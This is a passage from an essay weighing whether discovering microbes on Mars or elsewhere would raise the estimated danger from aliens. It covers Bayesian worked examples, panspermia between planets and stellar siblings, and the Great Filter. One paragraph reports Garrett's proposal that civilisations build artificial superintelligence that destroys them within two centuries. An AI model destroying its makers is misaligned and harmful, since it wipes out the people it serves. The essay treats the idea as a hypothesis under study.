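The absence of visible aliens has reduced the probability by a factor of ten, to one in a thousand. Vinding stresses that these numbers are rough, and accepts that priors a few orders of magnitude lower could be reasonable. But a figure as low as one in a billion is hard to defend unless one is almost certain that no civilisation could get here or that any visitors would show themselves.

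Vinding thinks that some UFO reports are hard to explain in ordinary ways. If he is right, the probability rises to about 17 per cent on his figures, mostly because he estimates that there would be only a 1.5 per cent chance of such sightings without aliens. If mistakes, faulty sensors and secret aircraft would produce equally puzzling reports half the time, the probability falls to 0.6 per cent, below his starting figure.

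Quiet aliens nearby would make premises 4 and 5 of the reply false, but they wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. Vinding argues that if they had wanted to stop life on Earth from becoming a threat, they would presumably have done so long ago. This argument is less reassuring if they object only to rivals, since humanity has not yet tried to settle another star.

Ivliev agrees that expansion would probably be quiet, with small probes that use little power, spend most of their time dormant and copy themselves only under strict limits. He also points out that the grabby model assumes expansion is easy to see. If it is quiet, an empty sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues allow that the changes expanding aliens make could be subtle, in which case expansion could be slower and astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky where alien territory begins.

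But Ivliev still concludes from the silence that there was probably never an old civilisation within reach, because its probes should have left something in the Solar System. His own description of the probes makes this less convincing, since a dead 10-kilogram machine could lie unnoticed on the Moon or an asteroid for millions of years, and he acknowledges that researchers have done little to look for one. He suggests searching the Moon, the asteroids and the stable orbits that planets share with smaller bodies. Finding nothing there after a careful search would be much better evidence than we have now.

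## How much should finding microbes raise the estimated danger from aliens?

On the models in the previous section, aliens are very unlikely to arrive in the next century. Finding microbes could still be evidence for dangerous aliens, because evidence can raise a probability and still leave it low. Someone who buys three lottery tickets instead of one triples their chance of winning and will still almost certainly lose.

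### A worked example

Suppose r is equally likely to be 1, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰, N is 300 million, and s × q is one in a billion. (Apart from N, these values are invented.) If every habitable planet had microbes (r = 1), the galaxy would produce 0.3 expansive civilisations on average. That value of r has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the other two contribute very little, so the expected number of expansive civilisations in the galaxy is 0.1.

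Scientists then examine one promising world and find microbes with an independent origin. To update, we multiply the prior for each value of r by the chance of this discovery if that value is correct, then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

| r | Prior | Chance of the discovery | Posterior | Expansive civilisations expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.99999 | 0.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1/3 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
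| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The expected number of expansive civilisations that the galaxy has produced has tripled to 0.3. The chance that there has been at least one has risen from about 9 per cent to 26 per cent, so there probably still hasn't been one.

### Who should change their mind?

The discovery gives more weight to high values of r, in proportion to r itself, so the average value of r rises from E[r] to E[r²]/E[r], where E means the average over the prior. If r is independent of s and q, nothing else changes, and the expected number of expansive civilisations grows by a factor of:

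E[r²] / E[r]²

In the example, E[r²] is 1/3 and E[r]² is 1/9, so the factor is 3. It can never be less than 1, and it equals 1 only for someone who was already certain of r. Keeping s × q at one in a billion, it varies a great deal with what a person believed beforehand:

| Belief about r before the discovery | Expected number before | Expected number after | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent sure that r is 1, otherwise 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.27 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
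| All values between 0 and 1 equally likely | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 1, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ equally likely | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Belief spread evenly over thirty powers of ten | 0.004 | 0.15 | 35 |
| 1 per cent sure that r is 1, otherwise 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 | 0.3 | 100 |

These people's estimates differ by a factor of 90 before the discovery and by a factor of two after it. None of the estimates ends up above 0.3, because r can't be higher than 1. The discovery would barely raise the estimate of someone who had always assumed that microbes are everywhere.

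The common reply is therefore consistent for people who are confident of its second premise, that simple life is common. But Brewer and colleagues found that the evidence from Earth's history doesn't rule out very low values of r, so most people should have a wide prior for r, like the one in the fourth row, and change their minds substantially.

Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, made a fuller calculation for a survey of every habitable planet within 100 light-years. They assumed that the galaxy has ten billion habitable planets, which would put about 3,500 within range. Their neutral prior gave equal weight to each power of ten, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁸ planets with detectable life. Starting from that prior, one detection would make it more than 95 per cent likely that the galaxy has over 100,000 such planets, with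 about three million the most likely number. A pessimist who had doubted that there was even one would have to take numbers in the millions seriously, while an optimist would hardly need to change their estimate. If the survey found nothing, the neutral observer would learn little, because 3,500 planets are a very small sample of the galaxy.

### What the silence rules out

We don't know s × q either. Suppose it is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹², whatever the value of r. In the most crowded of the nine combinations, r is 1, s × q is 10⁻⁶, and the galaxy should have 300 expansive civilisations. This single case raises the average to 33 before the discovery and 100 after it.

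Those averages ignore the great silence. Let v be the share of such civilisations that we would already see, either here or at a distance. The chance of seeing none is then:

e^(−vNrsq)

*Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) sets up the problem in nearly the same way. It models the silence as N planets that all failed to produce a visible civilisation, and the discovery of microbes as one success with probability r.

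If v is 0.9, the chance of silence in the crowded case is e⁻²⁷⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹⁷. Finding microbes favors r = 1 over r = 10⁻¹⁰ by a factor of ten billion, which is far too small to offset this, so the silence still rules out the crowded case after the discovery.

| Treatment of the silence | Expected number before | Expected number after | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 33 | 100 | 3 |
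| v = 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 4.3 |
| v = 0.001 | 25 | 81 | 3.2 |

In the second row, we would have seen nine-tenths of these civilisations, so only a tenth could exist unnoticed. That leaves 0.003 unnoticed civilisations before the discovery and 0.013 after it. The growth factor is a little higher than 3 because our not having seen any had already made r = 1 less likely, which made the discovery more surprising.

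Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, used wide ranges for every factor in the Drake equation, then accounted for our failure to detect other civilisations. They put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 per cent, depending on the method. Much of the uncertainty in their calculation concerns the origin of life. Finding a second origin would remove most of that uncertainty, so the chance that we are alone should fall.

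After the discovery, the silence would have to be due to low values of s or q. Low values make invaders less likely, but they may also be bad news for humanity's own prospects.

### If most aliens are hard to see

The third row of the table, which assumes that we would see only one expansive civilisation in a thousand, is less comforting. The silence is then very weak evidence against the crowded case, and finding microbes raises the probability of that case from 8 per cent to 27 per cent.

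Vinding suggests that v might be low because advanced civilisations might have strategic reasons to stay hidden, or because their light might not have reached us yet. Suppose there is one civilisation in every sphere with a radius of 300 million light-years, and most of them appeared in the last few hundred million years. A civilisation from another galaxy could have reached Earth by now, but we would still see most distant regions as they were before any civilisation arose there. Vinding calculates that even if one in four civilisations visibly changed its surroundings, the sky could still look empty.

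Usually we don't know whether v is low. Vinding gives at least a 5 per cent chance of seeing an empty sky even if there is one advanced civilisation for every 100 large galaxies. We can borrow his figure for our own galaxy by assuming a 5 per cent chance that all expansive civilisations are invisible and a 95 per cent chance that v is 0.9. Finding microbes then raises the probability of the crowded case from 0.6 per cent to 2.7 per cent.

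So for someone who takes hidden aliens seriously, the discovery should matter more than the second row suggests. But most of these aliens would have been in the galaxy for a very long time without harming us, so a high chance that they exist doesn't mean an equally high chance of an attack.

### If the chances rise together

The calculations so far treat r as independent of s and q, but Brewer and colleagues point out that the unknown quantities in problems like this usually depend on each other. Verendel and Häggström suggest that they might do so because the laws of nature make complexity either easy or hard to produce at every level. A more ordinary reason is that a planet with stable water and a mild climate might be good both for starting life and for developing it.

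Suppose that r, s and q can each be anything from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, with each power of ten equally likely, and that v is 0.9. If the three are independent, finding microbes raises the expected number of expansive civilisations in the galaxy about 22 times, from 0.00002 to 0.0004. If the three are always equal, the extreme case that Verendel and Häggström consider, the expected number rises about 220 times, from 0.0017 to 0.37.

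Verendel and Häggström think this last prior is too extreme to be a very good choice. There is some biological reason to agree, since the chemistry that produced the first RNA copier has no obvious connection with the merger that produced complex cells. A weak link between r and s seems more plausible and would put the growth factor between the two results.

Finding microbes shouldn't change the estimated danger for anyone who fully trusts Hanson and colleagues' estimate of how often grabby civilisations start. That estimate is based on the date when humans appeared, and it gives a value for the whole product r × s × q without multiplying the three factors. Someone who trusts it and learns that r is high should conclude that s × q is correspondingly low.

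### How microbes could travel between Mars and Earth

All this assumes that the microbes had an independent origin, but microbes on Mars might be related to us. About four billion years ago, both planets had water and asteroids were hitting them often, so rocks must have travelled between them. The question is whether anything inside could have survived. Turyshev (2026), in *Natural Lithopanspermia to Earth*, goes through the journey step by step:

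1. **Launch.** An asteroid impact melts or crushes most of the rock near it. But shock waves reflecting from the ground can throw off pieces near the surface without exposing them to the highest pressures. In one experiment, many cells of the hardy bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* survived a shock of about 14,000 times atmospheric pressure, and some survived nearly twice that.
2. **Travel.** The known Martian meteorites spent between 350,000 and 16 million years in space. Simulations suggest that about 1 per cent of the rocks leaving Mars could reach Earth within 16,000 years, and one in 10,000 within a century. On a trip of thousands of years, a few centimetres of rock might provide enough shielding from radiation. A trip of a million years would take half a metre to a metre.
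3. **Arrival.** The atmosphere heats only the outside of the rock, so cells 2 to 5 centimetres down could survive. The inside of one famous Martian meteorite, ALH84001, has apparently stayed below about 40 °C since before it left Mars.

Some trips may be even shorter. Davis, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Could life have been transferred from Mars to Earth?*, simulated the paths of rocks leaving Mars and found that some reach Earth within a few years, and perhaps within one year if they leave at the ideal time. They also exposed bacterial spores to ultraviolet light under a layer of dead cells, rotating them to imitate a tumbling rock. They conclude that living material could have made the trip under favourable conditions.

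Life could also have travelled from Earth to Mars, but a rock needs about five times as much energy per kilogram to escape from Earth as from Mars. Turyshev considers early Mars the only serious candidate for an outside source of life on Earth, though his default is still that life began on Earth.

### Why related microbes say little about r

Life on Earth had to start somewhere for us to be here. Once it existed on Earth or Mars, its chance of reaching the other planet depended on impacts, radiation and conditions on arrival, not on how easily life starts from chemistry. Finding related microbes on Mars would therefore be about equally likely whether r was 1 or 10⁻¹⁰, and the expected number of expansive civilisations in the first example would stay at 0.1.

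Microbes related to Earth life would, if anything, be weak evidence against a very high r. If life started easily on every suitable planet, Mars would probably have produced its own before a rock brought microbes from Earth, although the arriving microbes might have replaced the native life.

The hardest case to interpret would be a fossil that showed signs of life but not whether that life was related to us. Suppose related life had a chance t of reaching Mars and leaving fossils there. The discovery then has a probability of 1 if r is 1, and about t if r is very low. In the first example, the expected number of expansive civilisations rises from 0.1 to 0.25 if t is one in ten, but only to 0.15 if t is one in two. The easier it is for life to travel, the less we could learn from such a fossil. The planetary scientist Jonathan Lunine, quoted by Inverse, calls this a "conundrum" for anyone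 who hopes to learn from the Solar System whether life starts easily.

Life around another star would be much better evidence. According to *Minimal Energy Transfer of Solid Material Between Planetary Systems* (2008), the planetary scientist Jay Melosh concluded that life is "overwhelmingly unlikely" to travel in rocks between the Sun and its present neighbours. The stars are too far apart, and most rocks pass too fast for a star's gravity to capture them. Turyshev adds that if life is common in the galaxy, it must have started many times, because it couldn't have spread efficiently between systems.

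The strength of the evidence depends on those estimates being right. Balbi and Grimaldi found that if life could spread over about 1,000 light-years, we might learn nothing about how common life is in the rest of the galaxy from detecting it within 100 light-years, because the life we found could be related to ours.

### Hanson's sibling stars

Hanson has proposed a way such relatives could exist even if life is extremely rare. The Sun formed in a nursery with thousands of other stars, which later drifted apart. If life reached the nursery early, it might have spread to planets around many of those stars. Our galaxy could then contain several planets with life related to ours, even if there were no other life in the universe.

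In *UFOs*, an essay for general readers, Hanson supposes that life first arose on a planet he calls Eden, through an event that happens only about once per million galaxies. In his scenario, an impact billions of years later launched a rock carrying living cells that drifted into the stellar nursery where the Sun formed. Life then evolved separately on several planets, and one of them produced a civilisation millions of years before Earth did.

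This would be a serious problem for the reply, because our neighbourhood could then contain life even if most of the universe is empty. Vinding compares it to life on Earth, where humans shouldn't be surprised to share a planet with other animals even though most of the universe may be lifeless. The formula N × r × s × q doesn't apply to sibling planets either, since they would all have received life from the same source rather than each starting it separately.

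Hanson uses the idea to estimate how plausible it is that some UFO reports are due to aliens, before looking at the reports themselves. He breaks the story into four steps and gives each a chance of at least 10 per cent, assuming that the earlier ones happened:

1. Life from elsewhere reached Earth while the Sun was in its nursery.
2. A sibling star produced a long-lived advanced civilisation long before now.
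3. That civilisation decided not to expand, wants to stop its siblings from expanding, and came here long ago to make sure.
4. While it waits, it causes or allows encounters like those in UFO reports.

Multiplying the four factors gives a prior of at least 10⁻⁴. Hanson notes that the chance that a given person tries to murder another given person in a particular hour is below 10⁻¹², yet courts convict people of attempted murder based on testimony. A prior of one in 10,000 is therefore too high to justify ignoring the evidence.

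The fourth step matters only for explaining UFOs. Whether powerful aliens are nearby depends on the first three, and omitting the fourth raises Hanson's minimum to one in 1,000. Those aliens would already be here, so distance would not protect us, and the main danger would come if humanity tried to expand.

### Could life have spread through the nursery?

Rocks moved between stars much more easily in the nursery than they do now, because the stars were closer together and moving more slowly relative to each other. The main evidence on Hanson's side comes from *Chaotic exchange of solid material between planetary systems* (2012), in which Belbruno and colleagues studied rocks that drift out of one system slowly enough for another to capture them. *Interstellar planetesimals* (2022) puts their estimate of the chance of a transfer at 0.15 per cent. In a later blog post, *Panspermia Siblings*,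 Hanson uses figures from a 2012 paper on this kind of transfer. By those figures, about 200 billion rocks big enough to protect life could have left the Solar System slowly enough for capture, and about 30,000 of them would have landed on an Earth-like planet around the nearest star, if that star was like the Sun.

Adams and Spergel, in *Lithopanspermia in Star Forming Clusters*, got a much lower number. In a typical nursery where one system has life, they expect between 0.001 and 1.6 life-bearing rocks to land on habitable planets in all the other systems combined. Their estimate of the chance of capture for the slowest rocks is almost the same as Belbruno's. Their final number is lower mainly because they assume one living system sends out only about ten million life-bearing rocks while it is in the nursery. Nobody knows which assumption about the number of rocks is closer to the truth,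 because that number depends on how heavily asteroids were hitting the living planet and how deep life extended into its crust.

Timing is another problem. Adams and Spergel note that a rock launched from Mars typically takes 30 to 50 million years to leave the Solar System, by which time many star nurseries have broken up. Dust in space could also wear away a metre-sized rock in less than 250,000 years.

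Turyshev uses the most recent estimates, from Adams and Napier's *Transfer of Rocks between Planetary Systems* (2022). The expected number of times that life from the Sun's nursery would have seeded Earth is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁵. For life from the rest of the galaxy, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both figures would be lower if some arriving organisms failed to establish themselves. Using 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10 per cent for Hanson's first step lowers his minimum for the full UFO story from one in 10,000 to about one in 30 million.

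A reader commenting on Hanson's *Four Cases for Panspermia* adds a less convincing objection, that an impact would have to throw the rock out at more than 40 kilometres per second to escape from a star like the Sun, which would probably melt it. But the rock needs only enough speed to leave its planet. Adams and Spergel calculate that the gravity of a giant planet like Jupiter can then fling it out of the system.

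Hanson accepts that the rarity of rock transfer is a strong argument against him. His best answer is that life on Earth may have needed more time to develop than was available on Earth alone. Suppose that getting from chemistry to civilisation took twelve hard steps, about six on Eden and six on Earth. In the hard-steps model, doubling the available time makes completing all twelve 2¹², or 4,096, times as likely. Life that began on Eden would therefore have a big advantage over life that had to complete every step on Earth.

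That isn't enough to justify the 10 per cent. The advantage applies only if life came from an older planet outside the nursery, so we must multiply it by the lower estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If there were only six hard steps in total, the advantage would be 2⁶, or 64. Hanson also argues that the Sun's nursery was unusually large. A nursery of 10,000 stars would have been a much bigger target than one star, which could make up for some of the shortfall, but life would have had to arrive within about 100 million years to have time to spread.

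### Would the siblings be there, and would they behave like this?

The second step requires two planets in one nursery to produce civilisations, so the steps after the arrival of life can't be very hard. In Hanson's example, 10,000 stars would produce about ten civilisations if every star had a living planet and three further steps each succeeded one time in ten. Those steps are far easier than most versions of the hard-steps model allow. The first civilisation would probably also have to last several hundred million years to still exist when the second appeared. Hanson concludes in *Panspermia Siblings* that the story is "somewhat harder to arrange" than he had realised.

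The siblings wouldn't be close to us now, either. Another reader points out that stars from the same nursery should have spread through much of the galaxy, and finds it strange that a civilisation would cross such distances to visit us but never expand. Hanson answers that a strong central government might ban expansion to keep control. It would have to enforce that ban for hundreds of millions of years.

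Critics have objected most to the fourth step, that the aliens would let us glimpse them without hiding completely or making contact. Hanson replies that human societies often do things that seem to make no sense, such as fighting wars, so we shouldn't be confident about what aliens would do. One commenter answers that if we know nothing about the aliens' goals, they might do a huge number of things, so any particular one should get a very low probability rather than 10 per cent.

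The commenter is right that ignorance doesn't justify 10 per cent for one exact pattern of behaviour. But "sometimes visible" covers many patterns, and Vinding gives it 30 per cent, arguing that aliens studying us might occasionally reveal themselves by accident or as an experiment. The figure is still arbitrary. The same criticism applies to the third step, which matters more here because the danger depends on it.

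Finding microbes could make Hanson's story more or less likely, depending on their ancestry. An independent origin on Mars would suggest that life starts easily, which would contradict his assumption that it arises about once per million galaxies. Microbes related to life on Earth would show that life can survive a trip through space, which is one requirement of his story. They would be only weak support, though, because the trip from Mars can take less than a century, while Hanson's rocks would have had to protect microbes for millions of years.

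## Would the discovery be bad news about our own future?

A low s or a low q would protect us from invaders, but a low q could also mean that civilisations like ours usually destroy themselves before they spread between the stars. Microbes on Mars would then be a bad sign for humanity even if no aliens could ever reach us.

### The Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the universe: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and an explosion of colonies. As far as anyone can see, nothing around the billion trillion stars in view has completed them all. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly everything from completing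 the steps.

Biologists have plausible accounts of how life got through each past step, and engineers and economists have a plausible account of how our descendants could settle the galaxy. Hanson argued that these accounts can't all be right, because together they imply that we should see many other civilizations. If the past steps were easier than we thought, the ones still ahead of us must be harder.

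Hanson thought that most of the filter was probably in our biological past, because biological evolution is the stage we understand least. In his example, one star in 100 is suitable, nine biological steps each have an expected wait of about 30 billion years, and humanity has a 1 per cent chance of neither destroying itself soon nor permanently banning colonisation. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, multiply these probabilities. Each biological step took about 0.3 billion years on Earth, so each contributes a factor of roughly 0.01, as do the star and our survival. The product of these eleven factors is about 10⁻²², and the observable universe has about 10²² stars.

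### From microbes to human extinction

Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, applied this reasoning to Mars and concluded that he hoped the search for life there would find nothing. His argument gives no values for r, s and q, but it is easier to follow with some invented ones:

1. The galaxy has about 300 million habitable planets and no visible expansive civilisation. If the expected number of such civilisations were above 3, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. So r × s × q is probably below one in 100 million.
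2. Scientists find microbes with an independent origin on Mars, which suggests that r is at least, say, one in 100. Then s × q is below one in a million.
3. If s is also at least one in 100, q is below one in 10,000.
4. We have no reason to think we are luckier than other civilisations at our stage, so our own chance of spreading between the stars is also below one in 10,000.

The common reply relies on the result of the second step, because a tiny s × q makes invaders unlikely. Bostrom adds that a tiny product is good news only if s is the small factor, since we have already passed the obstacles that s measures.

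Bostrom also explains that a filter ahead of us would have to end virtually every civilisation. The collapse of an empire such as Rome wouldn't count, because a civilisation that needed several thousand years to recover could still have reached us long ago. Asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions are poor candidates too, because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. He thinks the most likely filter is a technology that nearly all civilisations discover and that nearly always destroys them, and he warns that it may be one nobody has thought of yet.

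### Why complex fossils would be worse

Suppose a single step accounts for the whole filter. Someone might assign a 40 per cent chance to the origin of life, 30 per cent to a step between microbes and animals, 20 per cent to a step between animals and civilisation, and 10 per cent to a step still ahead of us. Each discovery of independent life rules out the steps that such life has completed, and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion.

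| Independent life found on Mars | Chance that the filter is ahead of us |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 per cent |
| Microbes | 17 per cent |
| Fossil animals | 33 per cent |
| Ruins of a civilisation like ours | 100 per cent |

Bostrom says that a fossil resembling a vertebrate would be "the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover". Finding fossil fish with nothing after them would raise the chance that the filter lies between animals and civilisation, from 20 to 67 per cent in this example, but it would raise the chance that the filter lies ahead of us by the same proportion. Mars also lost most of its air and surface water, which would explain why life there stopped at fish even if the next step was easy.

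### Verendel and Häggström's test

Verendel and Häggström checked whether Bostrom's conclusion follows when nobody knows r, s or q. In their model, the probability that none of N planets produces a visible civilisation is:

(1 − rsq)^N

Finding microbes has probability r, and finding a civilisation at humanity's level has probability r × s. Verendel and Häggström start with a prior for the three unknowns, update it on the silence, and calculate the average value of q. They then update on the discovery too and recalculate the average. Like Carter, they don't count our own existence as evidence, though they say it isn't settled whether we should.

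They tried three priors:

- **Independent uniform.** Each of r, s and q is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, whatever the other two are.
- **Independent log-uniform.** Each is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1, whatever the other two are.
- **Perfectly correlated log-uniform.** The range is the same, but r, s and q are always equal.

Their graphs show the results for a range of values of N. With N at 300 million, their formulas give these averages for q:

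| Prior | After the silence | After finding microbes too | After finding a civilisation instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform | 1 in 11 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Independent log-uniform | 1 in 231 | 1 in 249 | 1 in 310 million |
| Perfectly correlated log-uniform | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 900 |

With either independent prior, the discovery lowers our estimate of q, as Bostrom predicted. The silence means that at least one of the three numbers is small. Finding microbes suggests that r isn't small, which leaves s and q. Finding a civilisation would also rule out a small s, leaving only q to explain the silence.

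The perfectly correlated prior has the opposite effect. If r, s and q are equal, the silence means that all three are probably below about one in 670, and they could be far lower. Microbes would be very hard to find if r were far lower, so finding them suggests that r, and therefore q, is close to that upper limit.

Verendel and Häggström doubt the uniform prior because it gives only a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance that r is below 10⁻⁵⁰, which is too small given how improbable the first RNA copier may have been. They also consider the perfectly correlated prior too extreme, although they show that the result still holds if r, s and q are very likely, rather than certain, to be equal. The independent log-uniform prior is therefore the most defensible of the three, although its lower limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is arbitrary.

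With that prior, microbes are hardly bad news, since they lower the average q by only 7 per cent. Before the discovery there was already a better than 90 per cent chance that s was below one in 300 million, which would explain the silence whatever r and q were. A slight suspicion that the three numbers are linked is enough to cancel the effect. If someone gives the perfectly correlated prior about a 7 per cent chance of being right and the independent log-uniform prior the rest, finding microbes leaves their average q unchanged. If they give the correlated prior a higher chance, the average rises.

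Bostrom's argument is therefore most alarming for people who are confident that microbes often evolve into civilisations. Verendel and Häggström still think his conclusion "has some appeal", but they call any result in this area highly tentative, because there is too little data to outweigh the choice of prior.

### The filter may lie between microbes and people

The origin of complex cells is the best-known candidate for a filter between microbes and us, and the language bottleneck proposed by Prokopenko and colleagues is another. If either is hard enough to pass, q could be high even if the galaxy is full of microbes.

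Finding microbes also matters less if the filter is spread over many steps. In Hanson's example, there are eleven steps, each with a one in 100 chance of being passed, so the chance of passing them all is 10⁻²². If microbes showed that the origin of life was easy, the other ten steps would have to account for that whole figure. If they were equally hard, each would have a chance of about 0.6 per cent, so our chance of getting through the last step would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

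Wilman and colleagues describe another possibility, the Gaian bottleneck, in which life may start easily but most young planets soon become too hot or too cold to sustain it. Earth would have escaped because life here spread quickly enough to help regulate the climate, for instance by speeding up the rock weathering that removes carbon dioxide from the air. On most other planets where life began, it would have died out while still microbial. Fossil microbes on Mars, which later froze and dried out, are what this hypothesis predicts, and they would point to a filter that Earth has already passed. Microbes still thriving on Mars would fit the hypothesis less well.

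Perhaps the galaxy has only recently become safe enough for civilisations. Gamma-ray bursts, brief and extremely violent explosions of stars, can destroy a planet's ozone layer from thousands of light-years away. Wilman and colleagues cite an estimate that catastrophic bursts now hit Earth about 0.2 times per billion years, down from about once per billion years when Earth formed. If bursts used to set life back everywhere, the silence might only mean that all civilisations started late. But even the older rate would have left many planets undisturbed for a billion years or more, and water shields life in the sea from much of the radiation.

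The Great Filter argument needs only a large N and an empty sky, so Mills and colleagues are only partly right to object that it depends on the hard-steps model, which they dispute. Hanson used that model to argue that the filter could be behind us. If Mills and colleagues are right that evolution faced no very improbable steps, s may be fairly high, and finding microbes would be worse news than the hard-steps model suggests.

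### Could civilisations survive without expanding?

A low q doesn't have to mean extinction, because q combines the chance that a civilisation survives with the chance that a surviving civilisation expands. If surviving civilisations very rarely expand, humanity could last for millions of years without leaving the Solar System.

Bostrom doubts that the silence can be explained by civilisations choosing to stay at home. Life on Earth has spread everywhere it can live, and most of the resources a civilisation might want are in space. A civilisation that decides to stay at home could change its mind 50,000 years later, a delay too short to matter. As with other explanations based on reluctance, a single civilisation that did expand would be enough to fill the galaxy.

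Extinction has the same weakness, since it too must happen to practically every civilisation. A physical obstacle would be a better explanation than either, because it would stop all civilisations even if they didn't agree on anything or share the same fate. Hanson mentions that interstellar travel may be effectively impossible, perhaps because the space between stars is harsher than we realise. We would then have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the Solar System at any speed. We haven't found such an obstacle, though we have never tried to send a working machine to another star.

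Civilisations might also stop growing because they have enough. Wilman and colleagues point out that exponential growth in energy use can't continue for long. If human energy use kept growing by 2.6 per cent a year, the waste heat alone would begin to warm Earth by about 2250. But if the population levelled off, even at several times today's number, solar panels covering less than a tenth of Earth's land could give everyone a high quality of life. If most civilisations stop growing for this reason, q could be low for a harmless reason.

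Wilman and colleagues also discuss a less pleasant explanation, Michael Garrett's 2024 proposal that civilisations develop artificial superintelligence before they settle a second planet, and that it destroys them within 100 to 200 years. This would explain why the makers disappeared better than it explains the silence. A machine able to destroy its makers might be better suited to interstellar travel than they were, so his proposal also requires that the machines die out or stay at home. Wilman and colleagues consider it more speculative that such machines would endanger themselves.

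In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes that intelligent species die out because they choose to have too few children. The worldwide average fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. If it settled at 1.35, Dougan's model gives a population of about 10 million in 2550 and 10,000 in 3000. The trend is real, but the forecast assumes that it will continue for a thousand years. Groups that kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population, and the explanation would fail if such groups existed on even one planet in the galaxy.

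### If our existence counts as evidence

Under the self-indication assumption, which favors universes with more observers, our future looks worse even if nobody finds microbes. Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that more civilizations reach our stage if the filter is ahead of us than if it is behind us, so we are more likely to be in a universe where it is ahead.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, worked out a simple rule for a universe in which some civilisations expand from galaxy to galaxy. Provided the rate at which civilisations like ours arise is uncertain over enough orders of magnitude, the assumption changes the probability of each value of q as follows:

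new probability of q ∝ old probability of q / q

Suppose q is equally likely to be one in 2 or one in 200. The lower value gets 100 times as much weight as the higher one, because when fewer civilisations expand, more space stays empty for others like ours to arise in. Its probability therefore rises from 50 to 99 per cent.

Olson and Ord show that we can't use the rule to reach the comforting conclusion that civilisations survive but prefer not to expand. If q is the product of several independent chances, such as surviving and then choosing to expand, the same rule applies to each of them. All the universal dangers therefore become more likely, along with the harmless reasons for not expanding. A survey that found no expanding civilisations would leave this estimate of q unchanged, and we would return to our original estimate only after humanity had begun to expand.

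Someone who accepts all this would have little extra reason to worry about our future if we found Martian microbes, because they already believe that life often gets as far as we have. The discovery matters more to those who, like Brewer and colleagues, reject the assumption. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* points out that if a huge filter in our past was already plausible, the silence is only weak evidence for one in our future. Finding microbes would rule out one of the main places where the past filter could have been.

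Other ways of reasoning from our existence may not be much more cheerful. Grace writes in the abstract of her thesis, quoted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), that all three popular principles she examined imply that extinction is more likely than people would otherwise think, although the result for the self-sampling assumption depends on the details.

Olson and Ord suggest a way to test the self-indication assumption. The assumption also favours slow expansion, by a much larger factor, because the volume a civilisation fills grows with the cube of its speed. Someone who thought the top practical speed was equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent of light speed should become 99.9 per cent sure it is 10 per cent. If engineers found that much faster spacecraft were practical, either the assumption or the model would be wrong, and we could also stop worrying about its prediction for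 humanity.

### Can every discovery be bad news?

Microbes, fish and radio signals can all count as bad news because we might also find nothing, which must then be good news. If we knew in advance that every possible result would make us more pessimistic, we ought to be more pessimistic already.

In the earlier example, there was a 60 per cent chance that the origin of life was not the filter and a 10 per cent chance that the filter was ahead. Suppose that if life starts easily, a search of Mars has a 20 per cent chance of finding independent microbes. The overall chance of finding them is then 12 per cent, and finding them would raise the chance of a filter ahead to 16.7 per cent. The chance of finding nothing is 88 per cent, and finding nothing would lower the chance of a filter ahead to 9.1 per cent. The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each result is, is the original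 10 per cent.

So we should expect a small amount of good news, with some risk of a larger amount of bad news. Bostrom sums this up as "no news is good news". Hanson says the same about searches for radio signals, and adds that a signal would be worse news the closer its source, since a nearby source would suggest that many civilisations have reached our stage.

Unlike Hanson, Haqq-Misra and colleagues think that finding many planets with advanced technology would be a reason to celebrate, because it would show that other civilisations had survived the problems we face now. The two views are compatible if we distinguish survival from expansion. Finding many old civilisations that had all stayed near home would suggest that we are likely to survive but unlikely to settle the galaxy. The signals Hanson had in mind could come from civilisations as young as ours, in which case they would not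 be evidence of how long civilisations last.

Technology would probably have to last a long time for us to find it. Suppose one inhabited planet in 60 showed signs of technology, and life on a typical inhabited planet lasted four billion years. Even if every inhabited planet eventually produced a civilisation, the technology would have to be visible for about 67 million years on average.

### What telescopes could show

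Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculated how many planets astronomers would need to observe to narrow down where the filter is. If a feature exists on a fraction η of planets, the number they must examine to have a probability c of finding it at least once is:

number of planets = log(1 − c) / log(1 − η)

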